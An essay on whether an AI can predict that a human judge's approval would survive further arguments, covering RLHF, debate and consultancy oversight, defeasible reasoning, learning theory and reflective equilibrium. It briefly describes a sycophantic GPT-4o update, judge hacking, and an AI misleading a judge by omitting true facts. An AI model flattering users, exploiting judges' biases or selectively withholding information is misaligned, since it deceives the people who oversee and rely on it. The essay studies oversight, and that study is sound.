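# Can an AI be confident that a human's judgment would survive further arguments?

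## Human approval, reflection and oversight of AI

AI developers use human approval as a standard of good behavior. They train models on people's ratings of their answers, and once a model is in use, they often ask a person to approve what it proposes. In both settings a person, here called the judge, gives a verdict on which answer is better or whether a plan may go ahead. But people change their verdicts when they hear new arguments, and no judge hears every relevant argument. The value of an approval therefore depends partly on what the judge would say after hearing more.

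### Training on approval

Developers usually turn human approval into model behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this adjustment as a loop in which developers prompt the model, rate its response, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely.

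Whether the approved answers are also good depends on the raters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model merely to sound truthful.

A rating records what one person thought at one moment, but according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard RLHF treats each label as a noisy sample of a fixed underlying preference, so that with enough labels the noise averages out. The datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater. They usually don't record what the rater had just been reading, how long the shift had lasted, whether there had been a break, or which objections the rater had never heard.

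There is decent evidence that people sometimes lack a fixed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people form preferences on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. In the classic example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having the equivalent "10% mortality rate". Working with two RLHF datasets, they found that dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They don't conclude that ratings are worthless, since raters probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better than the other. The problem arises mostly with unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

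A human's judgment can be consistent over time and still not survive further arguments. A rater could prefer the same piece of code every month for a year, then change their mind the first time someone points out a bug in it.

OpenAI ran into a practical version of the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' response. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, and that the clicks probably amplified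 it. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed a focus on short-term feedback that did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The clicks recorded users' real approval, but only of a single reply they had just read.

### Approval after reflection

An obvious remedy is to aim at reflective endorsement, the approval a person would give after thinking longer and hearing the relevant considerations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, applies this standard to people's reliance on AI. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer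 might not endorse that reliance, even if both are equally pleased with the code today.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a more formal version. Its starting point is that preferences change, so that judging an AI by the preferences people express during the interaction quietly favors their earlier or momentary states. Let τ be the whole course of events and θ_T the person's preferences at some final time T. Reflective endorsement is then

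J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T),

where D_refl measures how far the person, looking back from time T, supports what happened instead of rejecting it.

The formula's main weakness is that it doesn't specify T, the time of the evaluation, and an evaluation next month may disagree with one in ten years. *Constructive Alignment* fixes one horizon for simplicity and mentions alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a whole window of time. The AI's influence is also a problem, because the person will have spent the time before T with the AI and may have come to like what it does because of how its earlier actions affected them.

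The formula refers to a person who will exist, but the broader idea refers to a judge who has thought for another year and heard all the considerations, and such judges mostly won't exist. Nobody can collect ratings from that judge, so somebody has to predict them, and in many proposals that is the AI. It isn't settled whether even modest extra reflection helps. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether more time to reflect would improve raters' contribution to training, given that slower raters produce less data.

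### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Reflection alone won't help a judge who lacks the expertise to see what is wrong. A person reading a long program may have no way to tell whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when a task demands more skill and time than the judges have. Most proposals try to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that a person can make reliably, often with help from another AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain why one helper may not be enough. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, so a second system points it out. But the alleged flaw may itself rest on a mistake, which someone then has to point out, and so on.

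Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, lets that sequence run as a contest. Two AIs state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The whole scheme rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure at every step, and the favored answer changed each time. For this reason the debate does not stop when the judge feels ready to decide. It stops when one debater no longer believes that any further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns.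 (Some researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the two, and only the version with a judge matters here.)

Consultancy was introduced as a comparison with debate, to find out what the opposing debater contributes. The judge sees two possible answers and talks with a single expert, whom the experimenters have assigned to argue for one of them, with a 50% chance that it is the right one. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the method, designed it as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which an expert that the judge cannot trust tries to win approval and nobody is there to object. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not otherwise give may be artificially weak. Even so, *Human-LLM Deliberation as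 Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person questioning one AI system is already in a consultancy. Having an opposing debater seems to matter for human judges, since Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised their accuracy and consultancy did not.

### The bridge, and two kinds of counterargument

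Suppose a city engineer has to decide whether to replace a road bridge. An AI system recommends replacement because an inspection found cracks, and the engineer approves. Then a colleague objects that the inspection instrument was miscalibrated, and the engineer withdraws the approval. The AI replies that a second instrument gave the same result, and the engineer approves again.

The engineer's reasoning is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Further information can therefore overturn the conclusion even if every premise is true. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rebutting counterargument is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting counterargument attacks the link between a reason and its conclusion without giving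 any reason to think the conclusion false.

In his own example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, a reliable acquaintance, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it isn't evidence about the color of swans, and an incompetent ornithologist might still be right by accident.

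The miscalibration objection is the same kind as Simon's. It undermines the inference from the instrument's readings to the cracks, but leaves open whether the bridge has cracks. A load test in which the bridge performed as well as a new one would be a rebutting objection. To answer the miscalibration objection, the AI needs a reason to trust the readings, whereas to answer the load test it has to show that the test was faulty or that the evidence of cracks outweighs it. Repeating that the inspection found cracks would answer neither objection.

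Pollock also gives rules for working out which arguments stand once they start attacking each other. In simple cases one begins with an argument that nothing attacks. Here that is the AI's reply about the second instrument. It stands, so the miscalibration objection falls, and with the objection gone the original argument for replacement stands again. Pollock calls this reinstatement. (The second instrument also supplies a fresh reason of its own to believe in the cracks. In his system a conclusion needs only one surviving argument, so the result is the same.)

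The procedure doesn't always settle what to believe. If two equally reliable people come in from outside and disagree about whether it is raining, each argument defeats the other, and Pollock thinks we should withhold belief. An engineer with a budget deadline may not have that option, and neither does a rater who must choose one of two responses.

All of this depends on which arguments have been considered so far. Suppose someone discovers that the technicians calibrated both instruments against the same faulty reference block. This defeats the reply, so the first objection stands again and the engineer has no good reason left to approve. No one could have predicted this argument from the three earlier ones.

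### Average case and worst case

Assurance that a verdict would survive arguments like the faulty reference block can be average-case or worst-case. Average-case assurance gives grounds to think that few verdicts fail when the arguments come from a stated distribution, such as the objections other engineers typically raise. Worst-case assurance gives grounds to think that no allowed argument overturns the verdict, including the one an opponent would choose.

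An approval can be likely to survive random objections and still fail against a chosen one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand possible objections to the bridge plan, and exactly one would make the engineer withdraw approval. If someone raises 50 of them at random, the approval survives 95% of the time. An opponent who knows the engineer well can pick the fatal objection, and the engineer will withdraw. More random testing raises the first figure but doesn't protect against the opponent unless the testers happen to draw the fatal objection themselves.

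For many purposes, a low average error rate is good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lays out how a developer might argue that an AI trained through debate is safe to use for research inside an AI company. The argument relies on Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad actions cannot do serious harm, so it is enough to keep the average error rate low. More exactly, if ρ bounds the damage that any single decision can do and k is the delay before the developers retrain the system, the setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. In a high-stakes setting, a handful of worst-case actions can be ruinous, and Buhl and colleagues say that their argument then fails. Tearing down a bridge is closer to the high-stakes setting, because the city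 does it only once and good decisions about other bridges would not restore it.

Even when the stakes are low, it matters where the arguments come from. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic errors, such as a bias that a certain kind of claim reliably triggers. Training that rewards an AI for winning approval will tend to favor those claims, a result researchers call judge hacking. An AI trained this way is a poor substitute for a random sample of objections, and may come to behave like the opponent.

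### Three separate questions about a verdict

Whether the engineer would change their verdict at the second approval after hearing more arguments depends on which arguments they hear and what they find convincing. They might be convinced by a bad argument delivered with confidence.

Whether the approval is correct is a separate question, and for the bridge the answer depends mainly on the state of the steel. A clever but misleading objection could overturn a correct approval, and a wrong one could stand indefinitely because nobody ever checks the reference block. Some theoretical work does treat the two questions as one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that certain formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, whereas its own analysis allows for a person who carries out a check incorrectly. Defining correctness by human judgment is easier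 to accept for a question about what someone values than for a question about whether steel is cracked.

The AI might have excellent evidence about the steel but very little about how this engineer reacts to objections. Or it might have watched the engineer make hundreds of decisions and be able to predict the next reaction quite well, but rely on the same two badly calibrated instruments as everyone else to assess the steel.

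## What it means for a judgment to survive further arguments

The claim that the engineer's approval would hold up could mean several things. It could mean that no single objection would change the engineer's mind, or that no series of objections would. It could mean only that someone could always talk the engineer back into approving, or that the engineer would eventually stop changing their mind. These are different properties, and some notation helps distinguish them.

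### Four properties of a verdict

Let h be the history of arguments the judge has heard so far, in order, and let V(h) be the verdict after that history. Let A be the set of further arguments that people may make, and write ha for the history h followed by the argument a. Then:

- The verdict is resistant if V(ha) = V(h) for every argument a in A.
- The verdict survives if V(hs) = V(h) for every finite sequence s of arguments from A.
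- The verdict is recoverable if, whenever an argument a in A changes it, A also contains a reply b that restores it, so that V(hab) = V(h).
- The verdict settles if it changes only finitely many times along every infinite sequence of arguments from A.

A verdict that survives never changes, so it has the other three properties. A resistant verdict is also recoverable, since there is nothing to recover from. These are the only implications among the four properties.

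To see how a verdict can be resistant without surviving, suppose the engineer has readings from both instruments at the outset, and the only objections available are that the first instrument is miscalibrated and that the second one is. Either objection alone leaves one good reading of the cracks, so the engineer still approves. After hearing both, the engineer withdraws. An AI that checked the objections one at a time would have found nothing wrong. (The gap closes if people may combine two arguments into one message and the engineer reacts to the message exactly as they would to its parts in turn.)

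In the original story, the engineer's first approval was recoverable because of the reply about the second instrument. But somebody had to find that reply and make it before the engineer acted. Recoverability also covers only one objection and one reply, so it didn't ensure that the approval would survive the later discovery about the reference block.

A verdict that can be recovered after every objection may still never settle. The colleague could dispute the instrument's calibration certificate, the AI could produce a newer one, the colleague could dispute that one, and so on without end, with the engineer changing their mind each time. A verdict can also settle on the opposite answer from the one the engineer began with. This happens if the engineer withdraws approval because of the reference block and nothing afterwards could restore it. The verdict might have settled differently had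 the arguments come in another order, so even a verdict that is sure to settle may not settle on the answer the engineer holds today.

### Which arguments count

All four properties depend on what is in A. The widest choice is every possible string of words, including a forged letter from the instrument's manufacturer, a threat against the engineer's job and a thousand pages of confusing statistics. Probably no human verdict on a hard question survives all of that, and we would learn more from the failure about the engineer than about the bridge. This is still the right set to worry about if an opponent can say anything. Debate rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. That is closer to a hope for recoverability under this set, because it allows lies to sway the judge for a while, provided the other debater can answer them.

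A much narrower set contains only the arguments that people will actually make. These determine whether the engineer will change their mind, which is what an AI needs to predict if it only wants to avoid the engineer's later regret. But the AI partly controls this set, since it makes many of the arguments itself and can draw attention to a topic or away from it.

Adding arguments to the set A can only make it harder for a verdict to be resistant, to survive or to settle. But it can make a verdict either more or less recoverable, because a larger set contains more replies as well as more objections. So banning a class of statements could make a verdict less recoverable, if the ban removes a reply but leaves the objection it answers.

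True statements can overturn a correct verdict. The obvious compromise of allowing only true statements therefore keeps out the forged letter but doesn't protect every correct verdict.

### True statements that mislead

Philosophers ran into this problem while trying to define knowledge. Suppose a professor has excellent evidence that a student named Nogot owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another student, Havit, does. The professor's belief is justified but true only by luck, so most philosophers would not call it knowledge. In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge also requires the justification to be undefeated. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*, goes through their definitions. In the simplest version, a true statement defeats a justification if the two together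 no longer completely justify the belief, as "Nogot does not own a Ford" defeats the professor's justification.

But the simplest version also disqualifies beliefs that seem to be knowledge. A professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Tom's mother, a pathological liar, says that Tom wasn't in the library and that the thief was his twin brother John. It is true that she said this, and a professor who learned that she said it, but not that she lies, would have good reason to doubt what they saw.

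The professor's verdict that Tom took the book is therefore correct and well founded, but it does not survive every true statement, because the report of Mrs. Grabit's testimony defeats it. It is recoverable, since learning that she lies restores it. But if a disciplinary hearing ends after the professor hears about the testimony but before learning that she lies, Tom goes free. An AI could cause this without saying anything false, by reporting the testimony and leaving out that the witness lies.

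Lehrer and Paxson's first repair was to count a true statement as a defeater only if the believer was completely justified in thinking it false. The professor in the Ford case was completely justified in thinking that Nogot owned a Ford, so the fact that Nogot didn't own one still defeats the justification. The professor in the library had no opinion about what Mrs. Grabit had said, so her testimony isn't a defeater.

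This leaves a loophole. Suppose the library professor is also justified in believing, wrongly, that they were born in Miami. Then "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs. Grabit said that Tom was elsewhere" is true, but the professor is justified in thinking it false, so the testimony it contains can again undo the justification. The final definition closes the loophole by requiring that the believer was also justified in thinking false any consequence of the statement that would undo the justification. The testimony alone fails this condition, because the professor was not justified in thinking it false.

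The repair may well give the right answer about what the professor knows, but it doesn't stop the professor from wavering on hearing the testimony. Lehrer and Paxson asked which statements *should* count against a claim to knowledge, whereas V records what a particular judge would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* makes a related distinction between propositional defeaters, which lie outside the believer's perspective, and mental state defeaters, which lie inside it. The faulty reference block kept the engineer's approval from being knowledge before anyone had noticed the fault, but it could change the verdict only once the engineer heard about it.

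Recognizing misleading statements and setting them aside would help an AI, but whether an argument looks misleading depends on the evidence available so far. Hauptli quotes a textbook by Jack Crumley that describes a misleading defeater as one that can itself be defeated, because further evidence would restore the original justification. In the bridge example, the second instrument restored the engineer's justification, which would make the miscalibration objection misleading. Then the reference block came to light, and the objection turned out to have been good all along. The misleading statement was the reply that the second instrument gave the same result. That reply was true, but even a true reply can restore a verdict that should have been dropped.

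Peter Klein and Marshall Swain later tried to improve this distinction. Klein required a defeater to be genuine, and Swain required it to defeat the justification ultimately. *Os anulabilismos de Klein e de Swain e o problema de Gettier* (2010) offers counterexamples to both and argues that the result extends to every theory of this type. *Defeasibility and gettierization* (2015) defends the approach and agrees with an earlier verdict that it is "the only interesting game in town" among solutions that keep a role for justification. The dispute is about what knowledge is, and neither side's answer would give an AI a practical test for misleading arguments.

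### Safe belief

The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets call some beliefs "safe". *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) explains safe beliefs as those that agents retain whatever new true information they learn about the actual world. This is survival for an idealized judge, with A restricted to truths.

*Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011) models a judge who ranks possible worlds by how plausible they seem and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. In one example, a pollster named Charles wonders how Mary will vote. He finds it most plausible that she will vote Democrat, next most plausible that she won't vote, and least plausible that she will vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican, so Charles is wrong about the party but right that she will vote.

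Now an infallible source tells Charles that Mary will not vote Democrat. Charles strikes out that possibility and moves to the next one on his list, so he now believes that Mary will stay at home. Learning a truth has made him lose his true belief that she will vote, and this time nobody lied to him. If the source then adds that Mary will vote, only the Republican possibility remains, and Charles correctly believes that she will vote Republican.

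In the model, a factual belief is safe from true information exactly when it holds in every world that the agent considers at least as plausible as the actual one. True information can eliminate other worlds but never the actual one, so the worlds ranked highest afterward are at least as plausible as the actual world, and the belief holds in them. If the belief fails in some world v that the agent ranks at least as high as the actual one, learning the true statement "the world is either v or the actual one" would make the agent give it up. Charles's belief that Mary would vote was unsafe because he ranked a world in which she stays at home above the actual one.

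What Charles believes depends only on his ranking, so anyone who could read his mind could say what he believes. Whether the belief is safe also depends on which world is actual. An AI with a perfect model of the engineer's mind would therefore still need to know something about the steel before it could say whether the approval would survive every true statement.

### Why a single case can refute survival and no number can confirm it

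Suppose the AI instead tries out arguments on the engineer and observes the responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines two terms that describe what the AI could learn this way. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will rule it out. It is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will rule out all the alternatives. "All observed ravens are black" is refutable, because one white raven rules it out. It is not verifiable, because after any number of black ravens the next one could be white.

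"This approval survives every sequence of arguments" is the same kind of claim. A single sequence that changes the verdict refutes it. If A is unlimited and the AI knows nothing else about the engineer, no finite list of failed objections confirms it, because the next sequence could still change the verdict. A long run of failed objections can give average-case assurance at best.

If A is finite and nobody repeats an argument, the AI could in principle check every sequence of arguments, but the number of sequences grows quickly with the size of A. Ten arguments, used in any number and any order, make 9,864,100 sequences. A human judge also can't unhear an argument, so each test on an engineer starts from the history left by the previous test, and the AI can observe only one path through these sequences. To test from h again, the AI would need other people who resemble the engineer, or a simulation,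 and it would have to know that the substitute reacts as the engineer does.

The definitions allow a way out because both are relative to the set of alternatives that the inquirer takes seriously. If the AI somehow knew that the engineer would withdraw approval only if the bridge passed one of five named tests, then five failed tests could confirm that the approval survives. The confirmation would come mostly from knowing how the engineer decides.

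Recoverability is even harder to establish by experiment, because with unlimited arguments it can be neither verified nor refuted. Even if every objection so far has had a reply, the next one might have none. And if an objection overturns the verdict and every reply so far has failed, the AI still can't conclude that the verdict is unrecoverable, because the next reply might work.

### Settling without anyone knowing

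Learning theory has a more encouraging result about verdicts that eventually stop changing. The encyclopedia traces this branch of the theory to work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967. In this branch, a method succeeds if it eventually arrives at the right answer and then stays with it, which researchers call identification in the limit. According to *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Putnam used this standard to argue that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "confirmation functions" were not the best means of converging to the truth.

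For example, an ornithologist might see one black raven, guess that all ravens are black, and abandon the guess only if a raven of another color turns up. If all observed ravens are black, the guess was right from the start. If not, the ornithologist switches at the first exception and is right from then on. Either way, they reach the correct answer after finitely many observations. But in the phrase the encyclopedia borrows from William James, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer, so the ornithologist can never be certain of having reached it as long as only black ravens appear.

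An AI could do the same with the engineer by always guessing that the current verdict is final. If the verdict changes only finitely often, this guess will be right from some point onward. The AI can't tell when that point has come, because a verdict that hasn't changed for a year looks the same whether it has settled or is about to change.

It is harder to tell whether a verdict will settle at all. According to a theorem that the encyclopedia credits to Kevin Kelly's 1996 book, a method can reliably find the correct hypothesis only if each hypothesis is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable ones. "The verdict will settle" meets this condition because it means "the verdict changes at most once, or at most twice, or at most three times", and so on, and each of these is refutable. "The verdict will go on changing forever" does not meet it if every pattern of changes is possible.

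An adversary who controls the verdict can defeat any such method. The adversary keeps the verdict fixed until the method outputs "settled", which it must eventually do, since otherwise it would fail on a verdict that really had settled. The adversary then keeps changing the verdict until the method outputs "never settles", which it must also eventually do. If the adversary repeats these two steps forever, the verdict changes infinitely often and the method never stops switching between the two answers.

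An agent with only a few possibilities to consider may never settle, even when the information it receives is true. Baltag and Smets call it "totally unjustified" to expect otherwise, and their counterexample needs only three possible worlds and one sentence. Charles starts with his original ranking of Democrat, then no vote, then Republican. He hears a rumor that either Mary will vote Republican or he is wrong about whether she will vote Democrat. The rumor is true, since Mary will vote Republican. Charles barely trusts it, so he makes the smallest revision he can, moving the most plausible world in which the rumor holds to the top of his ranking.

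He currently believes that Mary will vote Democrat. If he is wrong, the most plausible alternative is that she will stay at home, so he comes to believe that. Then he hears the same rumor again. It is still true, but he now believes that Mary *won't* vote Democrat, so being wrong means that she will, and he returns to his first belief. Repeating the rumor makes him alternate between these two beliefs forever, and he never considers the Republican possibility seriously enough to believe it.

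It is doubtful how far this example applies to people. It depends on a sentence about Charles's own beliefs, and Baltag and Smets say that convergence is trivial when someone repeats a purely factual sentence. It also depends on Charles's weak trust in the source. If he treated each true statement as certain, he would permanently rule out possible worlds, and with finitely many worlds the process would have to stop. If he trusted the source strongly but not absolutely, his beliefs would still settle, but his conditional beliefs, about what he would think if he learned something further, might cycle forever. Someone like this could keep giving the same verdict while their reaction to a particular objection kept changing, which would make those reactions harder for an AI to learn.

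Beliefs also settle on the whole truth if there are finitely many worlds, the agent has either of the two stronger kinds of trust, and the stream of true statements is complete, meaning that it decides every question the agent's language can express. Baltag and Smets point out that an agent with strong but not absolute trust may never know that this has happened, even if it knows that the stream is truthful and complete. It may be unable to rule out another revision of its beliefs.

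### Superassertibility and truth

Settling is closely related to superassertibility, a concept from the philosophy of truth. In *Truth*, the philosopher Crispin Wright (1998) calls a proposition superassertible if someone investigating it could, in the actual world, reach a state of information that justifies accepting it, and if that justification would persist however much more relevant information they acquired. In terms of histories, the proposition is justified at some reachable h and at every extension of h.

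If the engineer's verdict settles, some reachable history leads to a verdict that survives. Otherwise, at every point some finite sequence of arguments would change the verdict, and an opponent could present these sequences one after another to keep it changing forever, which contradicts settling. The surviving verdict may not be the one the engineer gave first. Its survival also doesn't make the proposition superassertible, because Wright's definition concerns what the information justifies, and an engineer can become immovable for bad reasons.

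Wright thinks that truth may consist in superassertibility in some areas of thought but not all, because this requires an essential connection between truth and the availability of evidence. This is a reason to treat the engineer's two kinds of question differently. Steel might be cracked in a place that no instrument will ever reach. It is less clear that a fact about what the engineer values could stay hidden from every possible investigation, though people do sometimes seem to be wrong about themselves all their lives.

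Even the limited claim has critics. *Superassertibility and the Equivalence Schema* (2007) argues that Wright fails to prove that superassertibility satisfies a basic requirement on truth, namely that "it is true that P" holds exactly when P does. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that Wright overlooks that many of our tests are not "sure fire" even under ideal conditions. A sound bridge can fail a good test by chance, and the result temporarily removes the justification for the true belief that the bridge is sound. The Grabit case raises the same problem, except that there the misleading information comes from a mother's lie rather than bad luck.

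Another difficulty affects any standard based on what an ideally informed person would think. Wright reports Alvin Plantinga's 1982 observation that if "true" simply meant "what ideal subjects would believe under ideal conditions", we could not make sense of the thought that conditions are not ideal. That thought is plainly true, but people in ideal conditions would reject it.

The same thing happens with ordinary approvals. Suppose the engineer is unsure about the cracks and approves a further inspection before anyone touches the bridge. That is surely the right decision. After hearing the results, the engineer would no longer approve a further inspection, because there would be nothing left to find out. The approval was correct because the engineer lacked information, so it does not survive once the engineer has that information. A judgment about what was right at a particular time can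 survive, such as the judgment that, given what the city knew on Monday, it should have ordered the inspection.

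## Whether reflection leads to a single answer

Reflective endorsement is a usable standard only if reflection leads to a single answer. People who disagree about whether steel is cracked can come to agree because there is a fact to find, but there may be no such fact about questions of value. Suppose the engineer's city can afford only one project this year. Replacing the bridge would protect forty villagers from a serious danger, while resurfacing a busy highway would prevent more deaths overall. The engineer believes that public money should save as many lives as possible, and also that a city shouldn't leave a few people in serious danger to make everyone else slightly safer. No inspection can show which belief to give up. If a year of careful thought could lead the engineer to give up either one, an AI that wants to do what the engineer would approve on reflection has to decide which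 course of reflection counts.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method for thinking through such conflicts. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method addresses the worry that our moral judgments may depend too much on accidents of personality and history. We start from considered judgments, roughly the ones we make when we are calm, informed and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise one or the other, and we continue until all our principles and judgments fit together. Norman Daniels later developed a wide version, in which we also weigh rival principles and the background theories behind them, such as theories of what a government owes its citizens.

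Critics have objected since the 1970s that people with different convictions could all follow this method perfectly and reach different conclusions. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010), in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, imagine someone who starts out convinced that morality requires us to kill a person at random now and then. If he adjusts his other beliefs to fit, he can reach a coherent view that still includes this one. Kelly and McGrath suggest that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. That would exclude his conviction about killing, but then the justification for the final view would depend largely on whatever justifies the starting judgments. It also wouldn't help the engineer, whose two beliefs both seem justified.

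Two engineers could share these beliefs but hold them with different strengths. One might conclude that nobody should face more than a certain level of risk, and the other that the city should save the most lives. If each can answer everything the other can say, their opposite verdicts could both survive all further arguments.

### Simulated reflection

For decades the two sides argued about a process that nobody had specified exactly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. A simulated agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores each combination by

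Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F.

Here A measures how well the theory's consequences match the commitments. S is higher for theories with few principles and many consequences, and F is higher the closer the agent stays to its initial commitments. The three weights α add up to one. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always stops because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

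Reflection doesn't always lead to a single answer. In one example, an agent considers seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. The agent initially accepts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are consistent with one another, but no single principle covers them all. The agent can organize its views around sentence 1, keeping 4 and rejecting 6, or around sentence 2, keeping 6 and rejecting 4. The two results score equally well, so the program picks one at random. If the agent had initially rejected sentence 6, the result organized around sentence 1 would have scored higher.

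Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% of 500 runs from random starting commitments ended in a combination with the highest possible score. Of these, 75% also achieved a perfect match between theory and commitments. But the scores depend on the weights, and nobody has established what the weights should be. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. A person who gives more weight to faithfulness will keep more of their original convictions. The engineer could therefore reach different conclusions from the same beliefs and arguments, depending on how much they care about a simple theory.

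Later simulations with the same model covered 13,000 randomly generated networks of arguments, with two random starting points in each. Among the starting points that led to at least one perfect match, 77% led to exactly one. But when both starting points in a network led to exactly one, the two results were identical only 27% of the time. Reflection did bring the agents closer together, raising the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7% to 31%. Each network had only seven sentences and their negations, so we can infer little about people from the percentages themselves.

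In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to test whether a group would agree if its members reflected separately. Ten agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes/no features, such as YYYN. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features that can differ from the central case while the rule still applies. For some cases, the agent has an intuition to accept or reject the case. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, change the central case, change the tolerance, or postpone the decision.

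Suppose an agent accepts any case that differs from its central case, YYYN, in at most one place, but has an intuition that it should also accept NYYY, which differs in two. It can resolve the conflict by moving the center to either YYYY or NYYN. If it chooses NYYN, it will accept NNYN, which is one step away, but if it chooses YYYY, it will reject NNYN, which is three steps away. Two agents could therefore start with the same rule and the same intuition and end up disagreeing about NNYN without either having made a mistake.

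When the ten agents began with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. Sharing a starting rule reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it, and adding intuitions increased it because each one gave the agents another choice to make. The agents diverged little when they also shared their habits for resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, it is largely because their members talk to each other, which the agents never do.

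Their model probably exaggerates the divergence in another way. An agent, unlike a person, can never reopen a case it has accepted or rejected, so its early choices are permanent. This simplification helps guarantee that every agent finishes. Still, agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model can revise any commitment at any step, and they sometimes diverge too.

### Order effects among philosophers

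The order in which moral puzzles are presented also affects the judgments of real people, including professional philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave puzzles in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in another, someone can stop it by pushing a person into its path. People who have just read about the push tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who read about the diversion first.

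The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterward. Reflective equilibrium uses principles to correct judgments and judgments to correct principles, so it works badly if the same arbitrary influence has shifted both.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented. The result of a brief delay is weak evidence about what a year of reflection would do. But philosophers who reported expertise on these questions, or a stable opinion about them before the experiment, were no less susceptible to the effect. This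 is stronger evidence, since many of them had presumably been thinking about the questions for years. However, trolley cases are famous because they are hard, and the experiments give no reason to think that the order of presentation could lead many philosophers to approve of torture for fun.

### Ideal advisors

These people may have known too little. Ideal-advisor theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, the informed self says what the actual self should want in the actual self's situation. Under this version, the engineer was right to order a further inspection, because a fully informed engineer would still want the uninformed one to order it.

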